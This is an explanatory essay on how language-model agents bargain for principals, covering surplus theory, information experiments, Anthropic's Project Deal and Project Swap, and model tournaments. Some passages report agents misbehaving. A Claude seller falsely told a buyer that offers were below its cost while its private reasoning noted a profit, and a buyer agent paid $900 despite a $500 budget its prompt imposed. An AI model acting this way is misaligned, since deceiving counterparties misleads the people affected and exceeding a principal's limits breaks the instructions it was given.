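increase in own gain ≥ [α / (1 + α)] × increase in surplus

This is the same fraction as at the walk-away point, because the slow deal has taken the place of the disagreement outcome.

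| Package | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Surplus | Seller's payoff at α = 0.5 | Seller's payoff at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow at $80 | $20 | $20 | $40 | $10 | $0 |
| Fast at $95 | $25 | $35 | $60 | $7.50 | −$10 |
| Fast at $100 | $30 | $30 | $60 | $15 | $0 |
| Slow at $92 | $32 | $8 | $40 | $28 | $24 |
| Fast at $105 | $35 | $25 | $60 | $22.50 | $10 |

With a fixed surplus, sellers with different values of α all ranked the possible prices in the same order, but here they can rank the deals differently. A seller that cares only about its own payoff prefers fast delivery at $105 to slow delivery at $92, because it earns $3 more. A seller with an α of 0.5 prefers the slow deal, because the fast one gives the buyer $17 more. A relative aim can therefore cost the principal money even when the agents reach a deal.

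If both sides have an α of 1, the extra $20 is worth nothing to them together, just like the original $40.

Even if a supplier competes with the manufacturer and expects to lose $0.40 for every $1 the manufacturer gains, asking for $96 instead of $95 is enough to make the switch worthwhile.

### Why candour is expensive

The seller's agent needs some idea of what speed is worth to the buyer before it can propose a sensible price for fast delivery. But if the buyer's agent reveals that the figure is $30, the seller's agent could ask for $109, which leaves the buyer only $1 better off than under the slow deal and gives the seller the other $19. The buyer's agent therefore has a reason to understate the benefit. If it says that speed is worth only $8, the seller's agent won't offer fast delivery, because it costs the seller an extra $10, and both sides lose their part of the $20 gain.

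In *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986), David Lax and James Sebenius described a tension between creating value and claiming it. Negotiators create value by being open about what they want, but a more guarded other side can use that openness to claim most of the value. If both sides are guarded, both can end up with less than if both had been open.

No set of rules fully removes the problem. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* cites a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, which implies that when the parties' valuations are private, bargaining can't in general guarantee both that every worthwhile trade happens and that honesty is each party's best strategy. Better agents can miss fewer gains, but even two perfectly rational ones would miss some.

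### The fixed-pie error

Negotiators can also miss a joint gain because they never suspect that it exists. For *Social Perception in Negotiation* (1990), Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie had people negotiate over several terms and asked them what they thought the other party's interests were. Most began by assuming that the other party's interests were the exact opposite of their own, and those who corrected this assumption early earned more. Researchers now call the mistake of treating a negotiation as constant-sum when it isn't the "fixed-pie error."

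When a buyer asks for fast delivery, a seller's agent that makes this error assumes that if fast delivery costs the seller $10, it must be worth exactly $10 to the buyer. If that were true, no price for faster delivery would leave both sides better off. The agent might still offer it as a concession, but would have no reason to look for a way for the seller to profit from it.

The fixed-pie error is easy to confuse with a relative aim, because either can lead an agent to sell slow delivery at $80. But the error is a false belief, which the agent should drop once it learns that speed is worth $30 to the buyer. An agent with a relative aim (an α of 0.5) would still refuse fast delivery at $95, and learning the buyer's true gain would only make it more certain.

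The main experiments on AI agents and joint gains measure how much of the available surplus the agents obtain. A shortfall could come from a fixed-pie belief, but also from poor arithmetic, hard bargaining or ignorance of what the other side wants. Researchers could instead test for the belief as Thompson and Hastie did with people, by asking each agent before and after the negotiation how much each term is worth to the other side.

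*Strategic Tradeoffs* shows why an agreeable agent may not find joint gains. In its game, three players each start with ten chips of every colour and trade over nine turns. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1 for each of the other colours. If a red chip is worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another, moving it from the first to the second creates $0.70. The researchers calculated the best possible allocation for each game to measure how much of the available gain the players had found.

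In the simplest version, which had two colours, the purpose-built statistical agents reached 74% of the best possible surplus, although other players rejected many of their demanding offers. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro made concessions, sometimes offering five chips for one, but these created little total surplus, just as a price cut on the box creates none. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones behave quite differently.

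### When agents know each other's values

A person making a decision alone can't lose by learning more, because they can ignore what they learn. In a negotiation, what one side learns can hurt the other side and reduce their combined gain. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with language models. They tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in three settings: trading goods, bargaining over one item, and auctions. They kept the rules and instructions the same and changed only how much each agent knew about the others. In the main experiments, all the agents in a negotiation ran on the same model.

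Only the trading game requires agents to find joint gains by choosing among packages. Two agents hold different amounts of two goods, X and Y, and each prefers the good that the other has more of. They exchange up to eight messages and can swap any quantities they own. With the least information, an agent knows only its own values. With "coarse" information, it also knows which good the other agent prefers, and with "full" information, it knows the other agent's exact values.

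In one of the 90 markets, agent A has three units of X and one of Y, and values each X at 45 and each Y at 55. Agent B has one unit of X and three of Y, and values each X at 95 and each Y at 5. Each unit that moves to the agent that values it more adds 50 to the combined value of their goods.

| A gives | A receives | A's gain | B's gain | Total | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 X | 3 Y | 30 | 270 | 300 | 100% |
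| 2 X | 3 Y | 75 | 175 | 250 | 83% |
| 1 X | 3 Y | 120 | 80 | 200 | 67% |

Knowing which good each agent prefers is enough to find the best trade. If each prefers the good that the other has plenty of, swapping three for three must help both. If A also knows B's exact values, it can work out how little it can offer. B still gains 80 if A gives only one X for three Y, so B should accept. If A knew only B's ranking, it would have to consider that B might value X at 55 and Y at 45, in which case B would lose 80 from the same offer and refuse it.

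Erdogan and colleagues call a counteroffer "extractive" if, compared with the previous offer, it raises the gain of the side making it but lowers both the other side's gain and the total. If B proposes three for three and A answers with one for three, A's counteroffer is extractive because it raises A's gain by 90 and lowers B's by 190.

Exact values had opposite effects on different models:

| Model | Share of maximum gains, coarse information | Share of maximum gains, full information |
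|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also did better with coarse information, while Grok 4.3 did better with full information. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 already found nearly all the joint gains from the rankings, so knowing the exact values could do little except help them claim a larger share. Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna had much more room to improve.

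The counteroffers fit this explanation for the models whose total gains fell. In markets where B had more to gain from extraction, GPT-6 Sol's extractive counteroffers rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation, and Opus 5.5's from 0.63 to 1.13. But GPT-6 Luna also made more of them with full information, and its total gains still rose. An extractive counteroffer does no harm if the other agent rejects it and they then agree on a better deal.

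### Greed is enough to explain the loss

In those same markets, GPT-6 Sol's B agents gained 11.1 points of the maximum surplus from full information, while its A agents lost 22.5. This ratio of about two to one follows from the goods and doesn't require hostility. In the example above, A earns 45 by holding back one X, and B loses 95. An agent with an α of zero would also hold back the X.

Erdogan and colleagues also told the trading agents that their "sole objective" was the value of their own final inventory, and that the other side's payoff mattered "only for predicting acceptance". They told the agents not to stop at the first offer that helped both sides, and that equal gains and quick agreement were not objectives. Agents with less demanding instructions might have extracted less. The results therefore show that agents can destroy joint gains without trying to beat the other side, though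 they don't rule out that some models were also trying to do so.

As in bargaining over a price, a final offer would show which of the two aims an agent has, while a counteroffer can't. If the final offer were three for three, A would get 30 and B would get 270. A would accept if it were greedy and refuse if its α were above 1/9.

Greed also wastes more in this game than it would in most sales, because the agents have no money. If B could give A its three units of Y and pay 150 for the three units of X, A would gain 180 and B 120, and both would do better than when A holds back two units. A seller that wants a larger share of the surplus from fast delivery can likewise raise the price and still deliver fast. The losses in the trading game are a better guide to barter, or to contracts in which the price is fixed and the agents negotiate only the other terms.

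### More terms and more messages

Exact values become more useful as the number of possible packages grows. Erdogan and colleagues also ran the trading game with six and ten goods. With ten, agents that swapped everything they had plenty of would reach only 43% to 72% of the maximum, so they had to work out which goods to include. In the ten-good game, nine of the ten models did better with full information than with coarse information, and GPT-6 Sol did about equally well with both. Full information raised GPT-5.1's share of the maximum from 63.8% to 80.4%, whereas with two goods it had lowered that share.

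A supply contract with a dozen open terms is probably closer to the ten-good game. But this part of the study used only six underlying markets, each run twice with the names of the goods swapped. In the two-good version of every market, B had the greater opportunity to extract.

Agents can also learn what the other side wants by talking. Erdogan and colleagues found that lengthening negotiations from two messages to twelve raised GPT-5.1's total gains by 30.6 points when it started with the least information, but by only 2.8 points when it started with full information. Eight of the ten models showed the same pattern. So agents can find joint gains without seeing each other's private figures if they have time to ask questions and try out offers, but two or three rounds leave little time for that.

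The other option is to give the exact values to a mediator. Erdogan and colleagues tested this with four of the models, using a third copy of the same model with instructions to maximise the two sides' total gains. It proposed one trade, which each agent could accept or reject in private. The mediator came close to the maximum when it had full information, but with less information direct negotiation worked better, because the mediator had to make its proposal without hearing from either side. Exact values were therefore very useful to the mediator, which had no share of its own to increase, even though they made direct negotiations more wasteful. The mediator also had a different aim and different rules, so access to the values doesn't explain all of the improvement.

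The effects persisted when different models faced each other. Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 together gained 10.8 to 23.8 points from full information, depending on the type of market. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 9.6 points in markets where one side had more room to extract, and neither gained nor lost much in the others.

### Bargaining over one item

The single-item setting has no joint gains beyond the deal itself. A seller and a buyer bargain over a price, and any deal creates the same surplus. Erdogan and colleagues scored each deal at price *p*, with a seller's cost of *c* and a buyer's value of *v*, as

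4 × (*v* − *p*) × (*p* − *c*) / (*v* − *c*)²

This is Nash's product of the two sides' gains, scaled so that an even split scores 1 and failing to reach a deal scores 0. For the original box, a price of $80 scores 1 and a price of $95 scores 0.44, although the combined gain is $40 at both prices.

As with AgenticPay's GlobalScore, a low figure doesn't necessarily mean that the agents lost money. When the agents had six messages, Grok 4.7's average fell from 0.71 with coarse information to 0.17 with full information, even though its agreement rate rose from 80% to 100%. Its agents created more surplus but divided it much less evenly. GPT-5.1's average also fell, from 0.77 to 0.57, while GPT-6 Sol's rose from 0.71 to 0.83.

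Most of the uneven splits favoured whoever spoke first. With only two messages, one agent names a price and the other accepts or rejects it. When both GPT-5.1 agents knew the cost and the value, the seller took 97.3% of the surplus in deals where it went first and 0.4% where it went second. With six messages, those shares were 74.5% and 32.6%. More chances to counteroffer made the split more even for several models, but Grok 4.7's sellers still took 98.7% when they went first.

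With full information, the two-message version also tests for a relative aim, because the buyer can only accept or reject a final offer. A GPT-5.1 buyer that accepts 2.7% of the surplus acts as if its α were at most about 0.03. Its prompt stated that the other agent's payoff brought no additional reward, so this shows that GPT-5.1 can follow a mandate to maximize its own payoff even when the split is extremely lopsided.

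Neither greed nor rivalry explains some of the failed deals well. In one, Claude Sonnet 5 was selling an item that cost it 22.4 to a GPT-5.1 buyer that valued it at 26.6. The seller said that an offer of 25 was below its cost, although it had noted a profit of 2.6 in its private reasoning, and asked for 34. The buyer made a last offer of 26, which the seller refused, again saying it was below its cost. That offer would have given the seller 3.6 of the 4.2 surplus. Even a seller with an α of 5 should have accepted it, had it known the buyer's value. The seller seems to have kept bluffing after the bluff could no longer earn it anything.

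### Auctions with too much information

The largest losses came in the auctions. Each had three buyers and three sellers, and every agent submitted one price without seeing the others'. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. In that order, each pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices, until a pair's bid was lower than its asking price.

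With coarse information, the agents learned how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. With full information, they also learned the exact figures, which lowered total gains for nine of the ten models.

| Model | Share of maximum gains, coarse information | Share of maximum gains, full information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
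| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's share fell from 97% to 78%. Only Gemini 3.7 Flash avoided a loss.

The original box shows how this can happen. A seller's agent that knows the box is worth $100 to the buyer may ask for $85 instead of a price near the seller's $60 cost. A buyer's agent that knows the cost may bid $75. Each price would be reasonable if the other side were more accommodating, but the bid is below the ask, so there is no sale and the $40 joint gain is lost. In ordinary bargaining the agents could then move towards each other, but these auctions did not let them try again.

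The prices support this account. With full rather than coarse information, sellers on every model asked for more above their costs, and buyers on every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash bid further below their values. Full information did the most harm when even the least valuable worthwhile trade had a large surplus, because agents then had the most to claim. When that surplus was small, full information helped several models, including GPT-6 Sol, complete more trades.

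Erdogan and colleagues separate failing to find a good trade from failing to complete it. They score the best trade the agents put within reach, then subtract what they achieved. In the auctions, the first score stayed above 99% for every model, so almost all the loss came from prices that didn't meet. That high score is weak evidence that the agents can spot opportunities, because the auction did the pairing and the agents only had to submit prices in roughly the right order.

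Across the four models in this test, when only the buyer or only the seller got the exact figures, that side took a larger share. Each side would therefore like to see the other's figures, even if both would be better off with neither seeing them.

All these results come from models set to low reasoning effort. Agents that reason more might see that a high asking price risks losing the sale, but they might also get better at extracting value from the other side. Erdogan and colleagues' error estimates cover differences between markets but not between repeated runs in the same market.

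### When the agent doesn't know its own principal

Every agent in those experiments knew exactly what its side wanted, but the agents in Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) had to find this out from a person. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Claude-based agents then pitched and haggled on an open trading floor to get everyone a book they would enjoy. Agents in Anthropic's earlier Project Deal also divided money when they agreed on prices, but the Project Swap agents traded one book for another. Two people who each preferred the other's book could therefore both gain by swapping.

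Each participant also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared each ranking with the one that person's agent produced. The agents put 61% of pairs of books in the same order as their person did, which Anthropic calls surprisingly good for a five-minute chat. Random guessing would get 50%, so the agents learned something about people's tastes from the chat but missed a good deal.

Errors of this size matter because a swap benefits both people only if both agents are right. Suppose two agents agree to exchange a randomly chosen pair of books, each predicting that its person will prefer the new one. If each has a 61% chance of being right, and their errors are unrelated, the swap benefits both people only about 37% of the time. Actual trades may do better, since an agent can choose a book that it ranks far above the one it has, and it is less likely to be wrong about a large difference.

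Anthropic found that the agents traded well once they were on the trading floor, and that the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about the people they represented. If a person never mentioned a preference, a better negotiator or a more cooperative counterparty can't fully make up for that. Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the choice of model affected an agent's negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

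Commercial principals can make the same mistake with a mandate that covers only price. If the manufacturer's production line is idle, two-day delivery may be worth $30 to it, but an agent told only to pay no more than $100 has no reason to ask for it. The agent would also have to refuse two-day delivery at $105, even though that would leave the manufacturer $5 better off than slow delivery at $80.

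## Does the stronger agent take more from the weaker one?

In most experiments on price bargaining, the principal with the stronger model got the better price. But "stronger" can mean several things, and a model that writes excellent code can still concede too easily when selling. An agent's role, its instructions and the company that trained it also affect how the two sides split the surplus.

### One bicycle, two prices

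The best evidence from trading real goods comes from Project Deal, which Anthropic ran in its San Francisco office in December 2025 and published in April 2026. Each of the 69 employees who took part had $100 to spend. After interviews with the employees, their Claude agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the messaging platform Slack without consulting anyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the version of the market whose trades the employees carried out.

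The market ran in four parallel versions with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Anthropic didn't reveal this until the participants had completed a survey. Without random assignment, a difference in prices could arise because people who choose a better model also own better things. Here, the same person with the same instructions could have Opus in one version and Haiku in another.

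An Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent did, and bought it for $2.45 less. Each difference is about a fifth of the median price of $12. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $38 through Haiku and for $65 through Opus. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users.

Comparing average prices alone would have exaggerated the effect. Opus agents sold to Haiku agents for $24.18 on average and to other Opus agents for $18.63. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the item-by-item estimate of $2.45 for having a weaker buyer, probably because the two groups of agents bought different goods. Anthropic points out that even the item-by-item estimates may be too high, because the agents chose their own trading partners. If Opus was better at finding people who badly wanted an item, some of its higher prices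 came from better matches. Finding a buyer who wants the item more adds to the total surplus, whereas talking the same buyer up from $10 to $13 only moves $3 from the buyer to the seller.

Telling an agent to bargain hard had no clear effect in Project Deal. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the difference shrank to about $1, which could easily be chance. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics didn't pay less. Anthropic also found in Project Swap that the model mattered more than the instructions. But Project Deal had only 69 people and could have missed a modest effect. Anthropic notes that its findings are in some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompting strategies did affect how their agents performed.

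### Would the losing side know?

In the survey, participants saw what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets and rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Participants also ranked their results from the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results.

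Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. The numbers fit that conclusion but don't prove it. If the two ends of the fairness scale stood for the buyer and the seller, a person whose agent overpaid for a lamp and undersold a chair could rate one deal 2 and the other 6. Those ratings average to 4, the score for a fair deal, even though both deals went against that person. Only 28 people gave rankings, so at least 20 of them would have had to prefer Opus for a standard test to rule out chance. They were also ranking whole sets of goods, and someone who got the snowboard they wanted may not have minded paying a few dollars too much.

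But the participants could see how the same goods had sold in other markets, and ordinary customers can't. A supplier whose agent agrees to $72 for a box of machine parts doesn't learn that a better agent would have got $85. If people find a gap hard to spot even when they can compare results, few ordinary customers are likely to notice it.

### Who won 15,000 negotiations?

Project Deal compared two models from one company. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (December 5, 2026) reported on a larger contest among five leading models but did not name the models or the winner. The description matches the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, four of whom work at Yale. OpenAI's o3 won that tournament in both roles.

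All the pairings bargained over the same 600 listings of consumer goods, 400 of which had a price that could suit both sides. The seller always posted the first price, and the two agents then had up to ten rounds to bargain. The shares below cover completed deals in which both sides could gain. The last column averages each model's shares as buyer and seller, which removes the advantage of selling.

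| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Average of both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 41.0% |

Sellers posted the first price and took about 63% of the surplus on average, but posting first didn't always give them such a large lead. When DeepSeek-V3 bargained with itself, the seller got only 51.5%, but when o3 did, the seller got 67.7%. The opponent mattered just as much. As a seller, o3 took 88.4% of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which would mean a price of about $95 for the box of machine parts. When o3 was the buyer and DeepSeek-V3 the seller, o3 took 61.8%, which would put the price at about $75.

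Bergemann and colleagues attribute o3's success as a seller to its high opening prices, which left it room to lower the price only as far as each buyer forced it to. Tough buyers paid less than soft ones, and most buyers still bought. Economists call this price discrimination, which means charging buyers different prices according to what they will pay.

As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up 67% of the gain its last offer would have left it in each round, compared with 47% for o3. Suppose a buyer that values the box at $100 has offered $65, which would leave it $35. At Flash's rate its next offer would be about $88, and at o3's rate about $81. Despite conceding quickly, Flash closed deals in only 86.4% of its negotiations, the lowest rate of any buyer. An association across five models can't prove that the concessions caused the poor results, because a model that concedes too fast may also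 be worse at judging offers.

A stronger agent can also get a weaker one to accept a loss. In the 200 listings where no price could suit both sides, sellers accepted a loss in 5.0% of negotiations when o3 was the buyer, and in no more than 0.4% with any other buyer. Against o3, GPT-4.1 accepted a loss as the seller in 11.5% of these negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%, while o3 never did.

Every agent's prompt included advice to open aggressively and make progressively smaller concessions, so the ranking partly measures how well each model followed that advice. All five models date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model would win at the end of 2026.

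### Prices, profits and broken budgets

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), a different team from PieArena's, ran a similar contest among nine models in *The Automated but Risky Game*. The agents negotiated over 50 real products, drawn from a set of 100 that included electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's agent had one of five budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost.

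Again, o3 was the best at getting discounts as a buyer and at resisting them as a seller, and GPT-3.5 was the worst. Zhu and colleagues also tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The larger versions got better prices in both roles, whether they bargained with one another or with DeepSeek-R1. Because the six models come from one family, these results are better evidence that capability affects prices than a comparison of models from different companies.

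The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, the average discount differed by 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the average discount differed by up to 14.9 points between sellers. This may be because the buyer's agent doesn't know the wholesale cost, so even a good one can't tell how far the price could fall.

Zhu and colleagues' figures show that their game isn't zero-sum, although they call it that. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit rate per sale but earned less than the leading sellers because it closed too few deals. GPT-4.1 balanced profit rate and deal rate better, and earned 13.3 times as much in total as GPT-3.5. o3 was skilled with prices but closed fewer deals than average at every budget level, whereas in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament it closed the most. A principal therefore can't assume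 that a model will have the same deal rate in a different set-up.

Some agents also ignored their budgets. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent with $500 to spend on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The agent negotiated a discount but still paid $900, although the experiment's prompt told buyers to accept a deal only if it was within budget.

Stanford HAI reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than when both sides had equally capable ones. That 2% of the price can be a larger share of the buyer's gain. If the manufacturer paid 2% more than $80 for the box, it would lose $1.60, or 8% of its $20 gain.

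Buyers' agents also seemed to settle too easily when they had a generous budget, since they got larger discounts on the same products when they had less to spend. The budget limit itself explains part of this difference. An agent whose budget is halfway between the wholesale and retail prices can't pay more than that without breaking its instructions, so any purchase it makes within budget must include a large discount, even if it bargains no better than an agent with more money.

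### Creating the surplus and capturing it

In Liang and Xu's supply contracts, the seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. If demand is high, an order of 80 units creates an expected surplus of about $2,160, while an order of 60 creates about $1,795. The smaller order therefore loses about $365 of surplus, whatever payment the two sides agree on.

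Liang and Xu tested a flagship, a mid-tier and a baseline model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. More capable models produced a larger total surplus. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the flagships achieved 98.9% of the best possible surplus, the mid-tier models 96.4% and the baseline models 91.0%.

Two older models without explicit reasoning accounted for nearly all the contracts that lost money for one party. GPT-4o-mini agreed to such contracts in 36.2% of its negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is also a baseline model but can reason step by step, did so in 2.9%. The average for these three baseline models was 19.2%. In 79% of these money-losing contracts, the buyer had promised more than it could expect to earn. Checking for a loss is harder for the buyer, because it has to estimate average sales under uncertain demand, while the seller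 only has to multiply the quantity by $30.

The agents were also slow. They bargained for just under three rounds on average, more than twice the 1.25 rounds that perfectly rational bargainers take in the theory Liang and Xu used as a benchmark. Under the rules in the prompts, each round of delay multiplied a side's profit by a discount factor, such as 0.9. The agents therefore lost 21–34% of the best possible surplus to delay, depending on how impatient the two sides were.

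Firms are unlikely to lose that much in practice. A round between two language models takes seconds, so delay causes large losses only if something else holds up the deal, such as a person who has to approve each offer. Liang and Xu treat the figure as a stress test. In that test, the flagships averaged 3.25 rounds and the baseline models 2.75, so better models aren't always quicker.

The split of the surplus seemed to depend more on the provider. In self-play, buyers took an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. The order was the same when the agents could exchange only numbers, so persuasive wording alone doesn't explain it.

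These percentages come from self-play, so they can show which role a model's behaviour favours, but not which of two models would win. If a Qwen buyer takes 70%, the seller that gets 30% is also Qwen, so every model averages exactly half across the two roles.

For that, Liang and Xu had different models bargain with each other in both roles. The last column again averages the two.

| Leading model | Opponent | Leader's share as buyer | Leader's share as seller | Average of both roles |
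|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-Max | 79.0% | 38.8% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 64.8% | 58.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | 54.3% | 57.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 40.9% | 53.7% |

Self-play can overstate how well a model bargains. As a buyer, Qwen3-Max took 91.4% of the surplus from a copy of itself, but only about 60% from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and it lost to both overall. Its self-play share was so high because Qwen3-Max concedes unusually easily as a seller.

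### Is it capability or the provider?

Liang and Xu conclude that a model's provider predicts who captures the surplus more reliably than its capability does. They accept that the more capable model wins within a family, as GPT-5.2 did against GPT-5-mini. But Qwen3-Max, a highly capable model, was the weakest seller in matches between providers. They take this as evidence that a provider's bargaining style can override capability.

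Bergemann and colleagues' results, by contrast, suggest that the provider doesn't decide the split, because models from the same company finished far apart. OpenAI's two models averaged 62.1% and 45.9% over both roles, and Google's two averaged 58.8% and 41.0%. The gaps within each company are 16 to 18 points, while the two companies' best models are only about three points apart.

The results of the two experiments conflict less than their conclusions do. Liang and Xu used only flagships in the matches between providers, so they never tested whether a weak model from one company could beat a strong one from another. "Flagship" describes a model's place in its company's product range, so the differences they attribute to the provider may partly reflect differences in capability between the three flagships.

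The results for Qwen3-Max fit both explanations. In self-play it achieved 98.7% of the maximum surplus, so it could do the calculations. But when it sold to the other two flagships, the total surplus fell to 91.9–94.0% of the maximum, and it was the seller in all three loss-making contracts among 1,440 negotiations. A seller that was merely generous would have given away a larger share without reducing the total. Qwen3-Max seems to have been worse at the seller's job, whatever its general ability.

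The winners had a similar bargaining style, which was to open with high demands. Gemini 3 Pro's first offers claimed 82% to 92% of the surplus, and o3 opened far above its cost, while Qwen3-Max as a seller tended to add a margin to its cost and counter passively. But high openings aren't enough on their own. *LLM Rationalis?*, which compared four language models with human negotiators, found that the models took extreme positions regardless of their leverage, while people adapted to the situation. It also found that more capable models didn't negotiate better, which contradicts most of the evidence here. Four models are too few to overturn the pattern across six sizes of Qwen2.5, but the result suggests that progress on other tasks won't always carry over to bargaining.

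Training for the task can matter more than general capability. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that learned to bargain through rewards based on economic results. It obtained more than twice the surplus of much larger general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. Such training doesn't always help, as Bergemann and colleagues found with Qwen3.

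Within a model family, a more capable model is likely to bargain better. When the models come from different companies, general benchmarks and provider names don't reliably predict which will bargain better. A principal can test its agent in the role it will have, against the models it expects to face. If the principal tests a buying agent only against a copy of itself, it may credit the buyer for a low price that the seller conceded too easily.

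### The patience written into a prompt

Liang and Xu also told each agent both sides' discount factors, which measure patience. When the buyer was patient (0.9) and the seller impatient (0.4), the buyer took 70.9% of the surplus in self-play. When the discount factors were reversed, the buyer took 40.2%. Theory predicts about 91% and 13%, so the buyer's share moved in the predicted direction but stayed much closer to an even split.

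That 31-point swing is why patience accounted for 90% of the variation in buyers' shares that Liang and Xu's design could explain. But all the factors in the design together explained only 15.4% of the total variation, and patience alone explained 13.8%. Liang and Xu's calculation left out the provider, even though average buyer shares in self-play differed by 30 points between OpenAI and Alibaba.

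A principal doesn't have to tell its agent the truth about how costly delay is. Liang and Xu therefore distinguished the patience stated in the prompt from the principal's real patience, and looked for the prompt that earned the principal the most. When the real factor was 0.9, all nine models did best on average as sellers with an honest prompt. As buyers, five of the nine did better with a prompt that made them less patient than their principal. GPT-4o-mini earned $278 more with a prompted factor of 0.7, and GPT-5-mini earned $234 more. When the real factor was 0.7, seven of the nine did best as sellers if the prompt exaggerated the principal's patience to 0.9.

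These gains are probably overstated. For each situation, Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the results, so the measured gain could never be negative and chance alone would make it look positive. Further tests showed that the setting affects profits, but not that the same setting would be best again. The counterparty's agent also learned the prompted figure and had no reason to doubt it. In a real negotiation, the other side might not believe a buyer that claims to be in no hurry.

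### Winning more without wanting the other side to lose

o3 taking 88% of the surplus from a weaker buyer is not evidence of a relative aim, because an agent trying only to maximise its own payoff would do the same if it could. The researchers prompted the agents only to pursue their own payoff. Liang and Xu told each agent to maximise its own utility, and Zhu and colleagues told buyers to get the lowest possible price. Getting a cheaper product for its principal was reason enough for o3 to persuade GPT-4.1 to sell at a loss.

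In Liang and Xu's experiment, the buyer knows the seller's cost and can work out both sides' profits. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini bargained in the condition that most favoured a patient seller, buyers got about 26% of the surplus on average, and models of their class almost always reached a deal. If each buyer had a consistent threshold for the smallest share it would accept, that threshold, α/(1 + α), was at most about 26%, so α was at most about 0.35.

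That rules out an α of 1 but not a milder rivalry, and it can't show whether a model that usually wins is rivalrous. As a seller, o3 averaged 77% of the surplus, so it would rarely have received an offer bad enough to make even a strongly rivalrous agent walk away.

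## Does it pay to send an agent tougher than oneself?

A principal that only wants money may still do better by sending an agent with different aims. For example, a manufacturer whose agent is known to have a relative weight of 0.5 buys the box for $73.33 instead of $80. Economists use the term "strategic delegation" for choosing such an agent because of how the other side will respond.

### Tying one's own hands

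The idea goes back to Schelling, who argued that in bargaining "weakness is often strength". In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants the seller to believe that he won't pay more than $16,000. Saying so doesn't prove it, but he can make a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would refuse it, and a seller who knows about the bet does best to accept $16,000.

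An agent can serve the same purpose as the bet. Schelling imagines a board of directors that authorises its agent to pay at most $16,000 and then can't meet again for several months. Pressing the agent for more is pointless, because it can't agree to it. An agent can also help by having incentives of its own. An insurance company's threat to go to court over a car accident is easier to believe than a driver's, because the company has a reputation to protect in later claims.

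The tactic works only if the other side can see the limit and the principal can't easily change it. Even then, if the manufacturer's agent can't pay more than $65 and the supplier's agent can't take less than $90, the box stays unsold. Schelling also noticed that the seller can get around the bet by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer and threatening to sell for $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing.

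### What patience is worth

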